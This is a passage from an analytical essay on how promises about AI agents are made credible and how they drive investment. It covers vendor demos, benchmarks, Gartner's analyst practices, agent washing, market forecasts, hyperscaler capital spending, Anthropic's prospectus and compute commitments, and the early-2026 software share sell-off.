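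Companies that buy agents have less room to reinterpret the promises, because they have made staffing plans around them. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Australia's Commonwealth Bank planned to cut 45 customer-service jobs when it brought in agents. Olson reports that customer calls then surged and the bank reversed the cuts. Two cases are too few to show how common such failures are, and companies have good reason to keep quiet about reversals that nobody has noticed. Neither company turned against AI. Klarna kept its assistant, and Commonwealth Bank held the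 Sydney conference where Altman made his admission about jobs.

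## How promises are made believable

Few of the investors and managers who acted on these promises could test an agent properly first. They relied on substitutes such as videos, benchmark scores, analysts' reports or market-size estimates. These carry some information, but much of it gets lost before it reaches the person who pays.

### Demonstrations

In March 2024 a start-up called Cognition introduced Devin, which it described as the first AI software engineer. Devin had a code editor, a command line and a web browser, and Cognition published videos of it planning tasks, writing programs and fixing errors. In one video it took on a job from Upwork. Cognition gave only a few people access at first, so most viewers couldn't try Devin themselves. By late April, according to press reports, investors had valued the company at about $2 billion.

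That month Carl Brown, an experienced programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, went through the Upwork video. The client had asked for instructions on running an existing image-recognition model on a cloud server. Brown found that Devin had done something else, and some of the bugs it fixed were in code it had just written. He did the job himself in a little over half an hour, while the timestamps on Devin's screen covered several hours.

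A video of an AI agent can mislead even when every frame is genuine, because the company chooses which attempt to show. Devin solved roughly 14% of the tasks in a test of real programming problems. If a company films 20 attempts by an agent with that success rate, it has a 95% chance of recording at least one success. It would almost certainly record one with an agent that succeeds 90% of the time too, so the video barely helps a viewer tell the two agents apart. If a stranger picked a single task and watched the agent try it live, a success would be decent evidence of the agent's ability, because the weaker agent would succeed 14% of the time and the stronger one 90%.

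The closest thing to that test came in January 2025, when three researchers at the small laboratory Answer.AI described a month of using Devin on their own work. It failed at 14 of 20 tasks, succeeded at three, and had no clear result on the other three. The researchers couldn't predict which tasks it would complete. On one task, it spent more than a day trying to do something the hosting service didn't support.

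Devin went on to sell well despite the problems shown in Brown's video. Cognition reported that Devin's annual recurring revenue rose from $1 million in September 2024 to $73 million in June 2025. The company agreed to buy Windsurf, a rival coding product, in July 2025 and raised money at a $10.2 billion valuation that September. This success doesn't vindicate the original demonstration. Much of the improvement probably came from better language models, which other companies had trained and which Cognition could have used without the demonstration. But the early attention brought Cognition money and interested customers while it waited for those models.

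### Scores and trend lines

Cognition also published a benchmark score, which held up better than the video. It tested Devin on 570 problems from SWE-bench, a collection of bug reports and feature requests from real open-source software. Devin solved 79 of them, or 13.86%, when the best earlier score was 1.96%. That was about seven times the previous best, but Devin still failed on about six of every seven problems, and a company can choose which of these facts to promote.

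The comparison favored Devin, because Devin could run the code and try again, while the earlier models had written each fix in a single attempt. But about three weeks later, researchers at Princeton released SWE-agent, a freely available agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that scored about 12%. Anyone could then check that such an agent could do roughly what Cognition had reported.

A trend line persuades by making a future product look like the next point on a chart. METR drew its time-horizon chart to help people anticipate what AI systems would be able to do, including dangerous things. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia used the same trend in an essay for founders and investors, *2026: This is AGI*. By extending the line, it projected that agents could reliably complete a day of a human expert's work by 2028, a year's work by 2034 and a century's work by 2037.

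The first of those dates now looks too cautious, since the best agents' 80% horizon in software was already close to a working day in November 2026. The last date, though, is for a working century, or about 200,000 hours. That is some thirteen doublings beyond METR's 27-hour result, and METR can't time anyone on a task that long.

Investor presentations tend to drop the conditions attached to researchers' charts. A slide with room for one number will usually show the task length in hours and leave out the 50% success rate. The presenter then has to convert hours into dollars. If a profession has a million workers who each work 2,000 hours a year at $50 an hour, their pay comes to $100 billion, and a pitch can present this as the market for an agent that does their kind of work. But if only a third of their hours go on tasks like those in the benchmark, the agent does half of those well enough,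 and competition pushes its price down to a tenth of the wage, revenue would be about $1.7 billion. These three discounts are invented, but a real pitch needs estimates of all three, and a benchmark can help with only one, the share of tasks that the agent does well enough. Benioff's and Huang's figures of trillions of dollars for digital labour depend heavily on the other two.

### What happens in a briefing

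Organisations that buy software often pay industry analysts to be sceptical on their behalf. Firms such as Gartner, Forrester and IDC sell them research and advice about which products to buy and when. The political economist Christopher May, reviewing an earlier book by Pollock and Williams for LSE Blogs, recalls that people kept quoting "Gartner" on university computing projects, and that he assumed Gartner was a colleague until he had worked on several of them.

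Analysts learn about products partly through briefings, meetings of about an hour where a vendor describes its product and plans. According to TechTarget's *The Value of Early Analyst Engagement for Startup Marketing Success*, vendors pay nothing for them. Pollock and Williams cite a Gartner figure of 12,000 briefings a year. For their research, they spent four weeks at an agency that coaches vendors for these meetings, watched ten briefings and studied recordings of seven more.

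The founders in the study tended to open their briefings to analysts as if they were addressing investors, with a vision, a market forecast, some famous partners and a claim to be ahead of much larger rivals. The analysts, who hear such pitches all the time, became suspicious, and some founders took offence. Coaches then taught the founders to tone down the vision and bring evidence, such as paying customers who would describe what they had gained. Analysts want further briefings every few months and check whether the evidence gets stronger.

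A vendor therefore arrives with a pitch and, if all goes well, leaves with a more modest claim and a place in the analyst's reports. However, the vendor still chooses most of the evidence, and its coach knows what analysts like to hear. The account also calls for some caution. Coaches told the researchers that uncoached first meetings go wrong every time, but they sell coaching and so have a reason to say this. In *Appendix Research Design and Methods*, Pollock and Williams explain that they owed much of their access to long-term relationships built during their fieldwork, which may have made them more sympathetic to the trade.

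### How a category is created

Before analysts can compare products, they have to name the field those products belong to. Vendors then ask to be included, and the analysts set criteria for entry and draw a chart that ranks the vendors who qualify. One analyst told Pollock and Williams that after he publishes a report on a fast-growing new sector, the phone doesn't stop ringing.

The chart's format also affects how analysts define a category. Gartner's analysts like to include about 15 to 25 vendors in a "Magic Quadrant", their best-known ranking, because a chart with 200 dots would be unreadable. When a field gets too crowded, an analyst may split it in two even though the products haven't become more different. Gartner once replaced a single category for customer-management software with 16, based on what clients asked about most, and tracked another 48 internally.

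Vendors can also create their own market categories. Juvo, a financial start-up, used records of mobile-phone top-ups to judge whether people without bank accounts could repay a loan. It didn't fit any existing market, so its advisers invented "Financial Identity as a Service". Analysts accepted the label, and press coverage and large partners followed. *Strategic Categorization* (2017), a study of Gartner and software producers, suggests that producers may influence the creation of categories more than analysts do. It also found that Gartner reports on categories that are large or attract investment, and drops those with fuzzy boundaries.

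"Agentic AI" has attracted a great deal of investment despite its very fuzzy boundaries. The AI researcher Andrew Ng helped popularise the adjective in 2024. He argued that people should stop quarrelling over which systems were true agents and accept that systems can be agentic to different degrees. This was sensible advice for researchers, but it also meant that almost any product could count as somewhat agentic. That October, Gartner put agentic AI at the top of its list of technology trends for 2025. In 2026 it gave the field its own hype cycle, with more than 30 entries, according to the software vendor Tray.ai in *5 hard truths from the first-ever Agentic AI Hype Cycle*.

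### Agent washing

When buyers ask for agents, a vendor can build one or rename a product it already sells. Gartner (2025) called the renaming "agent washing" in a June press release. The renamed products include chatbots, AI assistants and robotic process automation, which is software that repeats a fixed sequence of clicks and keystrokes.

A buyer can often expose a product that has merely been renamed an agent by changing something halfway through a task. If an invoice arrives without its order number, a fixed script stops or files it wrongly, whereas an agent should search for the order or write to the supplier. The script may still be the better purchase. Gartner's Anushree Verma said in the same release that many uses vendors present as agentic don't need an agent. Renaming does harm when customers pay extra for what they already had, or when they try a relabelled chatbot and conclude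 that agents don't work.

Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling agentic AI were real. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, then at most 6.5% were real. Gartner's press release doesn't list the 130 or explain how they were judged real and counted, though it refers clients to a fuller report. The estimate is poor evidence for any particular percentage, but good evidence that analysts who meet many vendors thought most of them were exaggerating.

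Gartner has also defined agents loosely. In June 2025 it predicted that 33% of enterprise software applications would include agentic AI by 2028. Two months later, Gartner (2025) predicted that up to 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by 2026. The increase more likely reflects a wider definition than a sharp rise in optimism. In August Gartner described assistants as evolving into agents once they gain "task specialization capabilities", and many vendors accused of agent washing could claim that their products have these.

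### The cancellation forecast and the peak

In the June release, Gartner also forecast that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. It again gave no method, but it cited a poll of 3,412 people who had attended a webinar that January. Of these, 19% said their organisations had invested significantly in agentic AI, 42% conservatively and 8% not at all, while the remaining 31% were waiting or unsure. The poll covered investment, not cancellation, and people who attend a webinar on a technology are probably more interested in it than most.

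The 40% forecast is also hard to interpret without a comparison. In 2024 Gartner predicted that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after the trial stage by the end of 2025, so 40% may be only slightly worse than usual. The meaning of the figure also depends on which projects count. A firm that runs ten cheap experiments and keeps the best six has cancelled 40% of them, but may consider the effort a success.

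Gartner (2026) repeated the forecast on 1 October, with the same percentage, deadline and reasons. In 2025 Verma had partly blamed the models, which she said were not mature enough to pursue complex business goals on their own. The models have improved a lot since then, so either Gartner thinks that management and cost were always the main problem, or it hasn't revisited the number.

Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* places agentic AI at the peak of inflated expectations. Gartner bases this on "extraordinary market attention" and on its survey of technology executives, which found that 17% of organisations had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to within two years. That was the steepest planned adoption of any emerging technology in the survey. Agent washing makes the 17% uncertain, since an executive who had bought a chatbot relabelled as an agent could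 honestly answer yes.

Gartner's analysts use judgment, not a formula, to turn such figures into a position on the curve. They told Pollock and Williams that they drew on financial forecasts, briefings, conversations with clients and sometimes Google Trends. A different analyst may be responsible for each technology on a chart and has to defend its position to colleagues. One analyst said that as many as 400 people could haggle over a single chart. These arguments probably weed out some bad judgments. But placing a technology at the peak predicts a fall, which nobody could have observed when Gartner drew the chart.

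### How big is the market?

Founders often tell investors that they need only one per cent of a market, so their pitch depends heavily on the market's size. Gartner alone has published several market sizes for 2026. In May Gartner (2026) forecast worldwide AI spending of $2.59 trillion. Dataconomy reported Gartner's figure for agentic AI within software as nearly $202 billion. In July Gartner (2026) forecast spending of $64 billion on AI models and platforms.

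| What the forecast counts | Spending in 2026 | One per cent of it |
|---|---|---|
| All AI, including data centres and devices | $2.59 trillion | $25.9 billion |
| Agentic AI within software | $202 billion | $2 billion |
| AI models and platforms | $64 billion | $640 million |

These forecasts count different things, so they don't contradict one another. IT Voice's *Gartner Forecasts Worldwide AI Spending to Grow 47% in 2026* reproduces the breakdown of the largest one, in which infrastructure accounts for $1.43 trillion, or 55%, and AI models for only $33 billion. Gartner expects technology vendors to drive the infrastructure spending, with cloud companies adding capacity in anticipation of work from AI models and agents. An investor who treats the total as proof of demand is therefore relying partly on suppliers' expectations of that demand.

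The $202 billion figure is odder because it's about six times what Gartner expects buyers to spend on models. Gartner may be counting the whole price of any application that includes an agent. If a firm pays $1 million a year for accounting software and the supplier adds an agent that matches invoices, a forecaster could count nothing, the small extra charge for the agent, or the full $1 million.

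Forecast revisions can also be large. Dataconomy notes that Gartner's December 2025 forecast for total AI spending in 2026 was $2.52 trillion. Gartner later raised it by about $70 billion, which is more than the entire forecast for models and platforms.

Forecasts for 2030 are further apart. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner expects spending of $219.9 billion that year on "AI agents and assistants", a category it had just created, and also expects agentic AI inside enterprise software to pass $1 trillion. In 2025 the research firm MarketsandMarkets forecast about $53 billion for AI agents in 2030. Gartner's category also combines agents and assistants, though Gartner had accused vendors of blurring the distinction between them.

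### Restraint or salesmanship

Pollock and Williams think that analysts help to restrain hype. The briefings support this view, since founders leave with smaller claims than they brought. Analysts also have a commercial reason to be honest, because their main customers buy technology and may cancel their subscriptions after enough bad advice. Gartner has also been willing to annoy vendors. In October 2025 it warned that the supply of agentic products far exceeded demand and that weaker companies and their investors would lose out (Gartner, 2025). But Pollock and Williams concede that bold, unchecked claims are still common, and that they have found little evidence that analysts restrain such claims outside their own meetings.

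Analysts also profit from the excitement. Drawing on experience advising vendors, Chapple (2020) writes in *Category creation* that analysts who regularly compare products in a defined market get more inquiries and more business. People who sell explanations benefit both from confusion about a new field and from warnings about it. In its release warning of agent washing, Gartner also called agentic AI a leap forward, predicted that it would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, and advertised its own guidance on agentic AI.

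Vendors can use even warnings about hype as advertising. Gartner's report on agentic AI places agents at the peak of inflated expectations. In *2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle™ for Agentic AI*, the software company Hyland offers a free copy of the report and invites readers to discover why 42% of organisations plan to deploy agents within a year. Gartner sells vendors the right to distribute its research in this way.

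Both views are partly right, because they concern different claims. Analysts have good reason to challenge a vendor who says its product is the best, since their clients must choose between vendors. They have much less reason to doubt that the whole field deserves attention, since they would have less to sell without that attention. Gartner fits this pattern fairly well, as it has been harsh about individual vendors and projects but mostly generous in its forecasts of how large agentic AI will become.

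A public record of how Gartner's past forecasts turned out would help buyers judge its predictions, but only if those forecasts could be proved wrong. Gartner's forecast for agents in enterprise applications in 2026 would be hard to disprove because Gartner wrote "up to 40%", so any result from zero to 40% would count as correct.

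## How expected demand from agents drives investment

Much of the infrastructure spending in Gartner's forecast is for work that agents aren't doing yet. Investors fund AI companies, which sign contracts for computing capacity, and cloud companies build data centres to fulfil those contracts. Investors who lose confidence can skip the next funding round, but cloud companies can't reverse their spending on data centres they have already built.

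### Venture capital

Venture capitalists put $258.7 billion into AI firms in 2025, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. That was 61% of all venture capital worldwide, up from 30% in 2022.

Venture capitalists put $257.3 billion into AI in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. That was almost as much as they invested after the recent doubling, so their enthusiasm for AI is older than the doubling suggests. Since 2021, their investment in everything else has fallen by about two-thirds, which would have raised AI's share even if AI investment had not grown. Promises about agents might help explain why AI investment recovered from $123.6 billion in 2023, but models were also improving fast in those years.

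Most of the money went into a few very large deals. The median deal in 2025 was $5 million, but deals of more than $100 million made up 73% of the total value, and the five largest came to nearly $63 billion. Firms in IT infrastructure and hosting received $109.3 billion.

Start-ups labelled as makers of agents raised far less. The research firm CB Insights counted $3.8 billion for them in 2024, nearly three times the 2023 figure. Even if that had tripled again in 2025, it would have been less than 5% of the OECD's total. The label is a poor guide to investment in agents, because the big model makers sell them too, as does Anysphere, which raised $900 million in one round in 2025 for its code editor, Cursor. Agent start-ups may also need less money, since writing software costs much less than training a model.

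Even so, the gap suggests that companies that supply agent start-ups raise more money from the promise of agents than the start-ups do. An investor may believe that agents will soon process most invoices but not know which of a hundred start-ups will sell those agents. It is safer to invest in a company whose models or data centres most of the start-ups will have to rent.

### Capital expenditure

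Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spend much more than venture capitalists do. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the four companies' guidance for capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets, here mostly data centres and chips). The total for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion by October, which is nearly three times all the venture capital that went into AI in 2025. The companies have said they will spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely.

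They are using up their spare cash to do it. Over the 12 months to September, the four companies had $62 billion left between them after running costs and capital expenditure, 70% less than a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they brought in.

Some executives cite expected demand from agents as the reason for investing. When Nvidia published its results in May 2025, Jensen Huang said that "as AI agents become mainstream, the demand for AI computing will accelerate". The next month Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told his staff to expect billions of agents. On Meta's October 2026 earnings call, executives described the Muse agent as "very compute-intensive to run". They expected to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year and to earn a profit from it once its revenue had grown.

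In the remarks that Fitzgerald quotes from the October calls, Google's executives attributed their spending to AI in general. Amazon's attributed theirs to AI and to ordinary cloud computing, which they expect to grow along with it. They also said that Amazon's cloud business could reach a trillion dollars in yearly revenue in five to ten years. This promise is similar in scale to Benioff's, but Fitzgerald notes that investors were still disappointed with Amazon's results.

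Promises about agents explain only part of the roughly $730 billion. The companies would have built some of these data centres anyway for chatbots, search and advertising, and Amazon's total includes its warehouses. Amazon's cloud division accounted for about $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter.

### What the spending has to earn

A rough calculation shows how much revenue would justify a year of this spending. It is an illustration, not a forecast. If a company spends C on assets that last n years and wants a yearly return of r, it needs the same payment each year as a lender would on a loan:

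A = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

With C at $730 billion, r at 10% and n at five years, A is about $193 billion. If the companies have 60% of revenue left after paying for electricity, repairs and staff, they need $193 billion divided by 0.6, or about $321 billion, in revenue each year for five years.

| How long the assets last | Needed each year after running costs | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|
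| Three years | $294 billion | $489 billion |
| Five years | $193 billion | $321 billion |
| Six years for 65% of them, twenty for the rest | $139 billion | $232 billion |

The last row is based on Google's proportions. Google spends about 65% of its technical budget on servers and networking equipment that generally last six years, and the rest on data centres, whose useful lives range from seven to forty years.

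The result depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful, and recent evidence supports longer estimates. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, reports that prices for two families of older Nvidia chips, one dating from 2020, rose by 30% to 50% in a single quarter at CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power. But old chips are worth most during a shortage, and these prices could fall quickly once enough new chips arrive.

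The figures in the table are for one year's spending. If the four companies spent $730 billion every year on assets that lasted five years, they would need about $1.6 trillion in annual revenue by the fifth year.

Sums like these help explain why agents matter so much to the people raising the money. At $20 a month, it would take more than 1.3 billion paying subscribers to bring in $321 billion a year, and most people who use chatbots don't pay, so a company that expects to sell only chatbots would struggle to justify the spending. If employers would pay $10,000 a year for agents to take over part of an office worker's job, 32 million such workers would be enough, which is a fairly modest share of the world's office jobs.

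Some of the revenue can come from sources other than agents, including existing products. For example, extra advertising revenue counts if AI helps Meta earn it. But only the part of a model maker's revenue that reaches data centre owners counts. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about 48 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing, so its customers had to pay about two dollars for its computing suppliers to receive one.

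### Anthropic's revenue

That figure comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October, before selling shares to the public for the first time. It compares the company's sales with what it has agreed to buy in unusual detail.

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). It then grew by 132% in the first quarter of 2026 and by 144% in the second. In the third quarter, it rose by another 47% to $17.0 billion, according to an amended prospectus described in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

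Some forecasts were far too low. In May, Gartner expected worldwide spending on AI models to reach $33 billion in 2026. Anthropic alone took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Gartner may define the category more narrowly, but it's hard to see how its figure could have been right.

Much of this revenue probably comes from agents. Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, divides the history of AI in programming into the periods before and after Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, took off at the end of 2025, just before the two quarters of fastest growth. He reports that business customers' heavy users of Claude Code (those at the 95th percentile) spend about 20 times as much a month as business users who don't use it. This comparison exaggerates the agent's effect on spending, because it compares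 heavy users with ordinary ones. Hobart adds that programmers use Claude Code to build products that also use Anthropic's models, such as trip planners and email sorters, so one sale can lead to others.

The timing suggests that capability did more than promises to increase companies' spending on Anthropic's agents. Companies had been hearing about agents since 2024, but they started spending heavily on Anthropic's only after those agents had become good at programming. Most of these companies pay by usage, so they can stop if an agent doesn't work well.

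Revenue has also grown faster than the cost of computing. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026, it took in more than $2. It made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and on a $2.0 billion accounting charge for matching donations.

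### Counting the commitments

Anthropic's compute commitments, its contracts to buy computing capacity over future years, are much larger than its revenue, though how much larger depends on what is counted. Within two days of the S-1 filing, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) highlighted $441 billion of commitments, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the total at roughly $800 billion.

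Both figures are defensible. The October filing left the overall total blank, so readers had to add up the contracts themselves. Tully looked at seven contracts worth $630 billion and reported that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of them by value, or $441 billion. Mowshowitz's figure covers compute commitments as a whole. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives a similar total of up to $750 billion, which combines cloud computing purchases with chip leases.

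A right to cancel can make the amount a company is committed to spend much smaller than a contract's full value. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes a contract for Anthropic to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, or up to $45 billion in all. Either side could leave with 90 days' notice, so at any time Anthropic was committed to only about three months' payments, or $3.75 billion.

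The amended filings gave an official total of $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November, including contracts signed after the end of September.

| What the figure counts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contracts that Anthropic can't cancel, among seven large ones | $441 billion |
| All seven of those contracts | $630 billion |
| Cloud purchases and chip leases, on Kahn's count | Up to $750 billion |
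| All compute commitments, on Mowshowitz's count | Roughly $800 billion |
| All purchase and lease commitments in the 10 November filing | $900.9 billion |

Anthropic's compute payments run until 2045. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The first year's payments are slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion. After that, payments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. To keep compute spending at half of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $234 billion a year, roughly three and a half times its current rate.

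That is a lot of growth, but less than Anthropic had in the first nine months of 2026. The company also held more than $120 billion in cash and short-term investments before going public, so it could survive a bad year or two, but probably not a bad decade.

### The plan to automate research

About 80% of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went to models it hadn't yet sold. Kahn reports that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on computing to run its models for customers.

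In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's business plan centers on using AI to improve AI, which is called "closing the loop". He says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If agents do more of the research, Anthropic gets better models sooner, earns more from them and can pay for more computing, some of which runs more research agents. An investor who believes this can justify far more spending than current customers would support.

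Anthropic wrote in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its own safety framework for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". METR found that research at Anthropic was already advancing about twice as fast as before, which makes this claim more credible than most promises about agents.

Faster research doesn't guarantee higher profits. If OpenAI and Google speed up as much as Anthropic does, customers may get most of the benefit through lower prices. Research could also make models so much cheaper to run that Anthropic needs less capacity than it has booked, although cheaper agents might equally attract enough new work to use that capacity.

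### Why a prospectus carries more legal risk than a keynote

Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement contained an important falsehood or was misleading because it left something out. They don't have to prove that anyone lied. Directors and the banks that sell the shares (22 in Anthropic's case) can also be liable, unless they show that they checked the statements with reasonable care.

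An investor who sues over a keynote usually has to prove fraud, which means showing that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth, and that investors lost money by relying on it. If the company is private, few people will have traded its shares. It's hard to imagine anyone winning a case against Altman for writing that agents "may" join the workforce.

Forecasts also get less legal protection in a prospectus. Since 1995, US law has protected listed companies from many private lawsuits over forecasts that come with adequate warnings. This protection helps Benioff when he predicts a billion agents, but it doesn't cover a company's first public offering. Courts still allow for honest opinions that turn out wrong, so a prospectus can contain predictions, but lawyers review them carefully.

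The law also restricts what a company can say before a share offering. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. In the notice, the company said it hadn't set a price or number of shares and cited the rule that allowed the announcement. It didn't mention what Claude could do.

The effect shows in the wording of the prospectus. Anthropic wrote, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time," which few chief executives would say in a presentation. But legal risk also makes a prospectus too gloomy. A company is harder to sue over a danger it has disclosed, so its lawyers have reason to list every one they can think of, from lost customers to catastrophe. The cover states that the SEC doesn't vouch for the contents. The revenue figures and contract totals deserve more trust than anything said on stage, but the list of risks is a poor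 guide to what the company expects to happen.

The statement about accelerated research appears among the risk factors, but an investor who hopes to own part of a self-improving business could easily read it as good news.

Investors still bought Anthropic's shares at $83 each, above the expected range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The next day the shares opened 34% higher, briefly taking the valuation above $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

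Current earnings can't explain such a price, so buyers were paying mostly for expected future earnings. Anthropic's promises may not have persuaded them, since revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year and investors could simply have expected that growth to continue. The first-day jump is weak evidence too, because banks often price new shares below what the market will pay.

### Too much capacity or too little?

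Parmy Olson argues that the use of agents would have to grow at least twentyfold to justify the investment. Companies that rent out computing power can't keep up with demand, even though the tiny share of Uber orders that agents place makes such growth look hopeless. Thoelcke reports that CoreWeave is "largely sold out through 2027" and has about $132.5 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Oracle had 97.9% of its AI chips in use and was charging 20% more when customers renewed. Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals fit the same pattern, and Microsoft lowered its 2026 guidance by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

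These facts are compatible because the firms renting the chips and the people using the agents are different groups. A chip is equally busy whether it is training next year's model or serving a paying customer, and at Anthropic most of the spending was on research. A chip shortage therefore shows that AI companies have some customers and expect a great many more, but it can't show that enough will come.

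Some of the demand is also circular. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on that company's cloud. The cloud company can then report $10 billion in sales that its own investment funded. The developer does use the chips, but the sales aren't evidence that anyone else wants the product.

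Twentyfold growth is more plausible than it sounds, at least for business customers. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its third-quarter pace of 47% a quarter, it would grow twentyfold in just under two years. It almost certainly won't keep that pace, since twenty times its current annual rate would be nearly $1.4 trillion. Businesses' software budgets aren't big enough to cover that, so much of the money would have to come from wages.

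More use doesn't require proportionally more computing. If Meta makes Muse ten times as efficient, twenty times as many errands will need only twice the capacity. That would lower Meta's cost per errand, but data centre owners need revenue, and competition may turn most of the saving into lower prices. Olson's doubts are most persuasive for consumer agents, which few people use and which earn little per task. They are less persuasive for programming, where the evidence of real demand is strong.

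### How contracts turn a forecast into an obligation

At a conference in December 2025, according to EconoTimes, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic can't wait to see how much demand there will be, because it has to arrange capacity years before it knows what revenue the capacity will bring. The company loses customers to competitors if it books too little and may be unable to pay if it books too much. He said that it plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

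When Anthropic signs a contract for cloud capacity, it commits to paying for much of the demand it forecasts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total, even if it never uses the capacity. Anthropic pays only as the capacity is delivered, so construction delays also delay the cloud companies' revenue from these contracts.

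The suppliers then make commitments of their own. By the end of June, Anthropic had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that hadn't yet begun, but it had spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) explains that other companies carry the assets on their books and can finance the building because Anthropic has promised to pay. Google, which has many customers besides Anthropic, reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments in October. One company's estimate of how many people will want agents can therefore affect the plans of chip makers and power companies that have no view about agents.

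Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. The company has been offering discounts to those who sign for several years, and by June customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic's own commitments to its suppliers were more than eighty times as large.

Van Lente's promise–requirement cycle usually involves a target that supporters can relax if they still believe in the project, but a contract is harder to relax. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. The company now needs growth that was once a prediction, so its managers have a stronger reason to promote agents, whatever they privately think of them.

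Fixed payments also change how a company sets prices. Suppose a developer owes $100 million for capacity that it can't fill at the normal price. If it can earn $60 million by selling agents cheaply, it should do so, because a loss of $40 million is better than a loss of $100 million. Its rivals have signed similar contracts and will reason the same way. A shortfall in demand could therefore make agents cheaper and more common, while investors lose a lot of money.

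The contracts also differ in length. Some of the power deals behind Anthropic's data centres run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. Whoever signs a 20-year power deal is betting that people will still want that much computing at that site after three or four generations of chips.

Even a contract that a customer can't cancel is only as good as the customer's ability to pay. If Anthropic fell far short of what it owed, its suppliers would probably renegotiate, since bankrupting one of their largest customers would leave them with empty data centers. If the data centers did empty, someone else could run agents in them at a lower cost than the people who paid for them. Bakker and Budde's study of hydrogen also suggests that long-term commitments can keep a technology going after enthusiasm fades, so a collapse would probably hurt the AI industry's investors more than its technology.

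## The fall in software shares in early 2026

In early 2026, software shares fell steeply after Anthropic released add-ons for an existing agent. This is the closest thing so far to a natural experiment on whether announcements about agents affect investment, because share prices can react to an announcement the same day. Companies plan data centres over months and for many reasons, so it is hard to say how much of that spending any one promise caused.

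The article *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* gives a timeline of the fall. On 12 January Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that can read and edit files in a folder the user gives it access to. On Friday 30 January it released 11 free plugins, most of them for a specific kind of work, such as legal review, sales or financial analysis. On Tuesday 3 February the S&P software and services index fell 4%. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, fell 16%, and LegalZoom nearly 20%. Security-software shares fell after 20 February, when Anthropic introduced a tool that finds and patches vulnerabilities. By 23 February the index had lost a quarter of its value since Cowork's launch. The next day Anthropic announced that Cowork would connect to products from Salesforce, Intuit, Docusign and others, and software shares recovered some of their losses.

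A strategist at the investment bank Jefferies called the episode the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent over the web.

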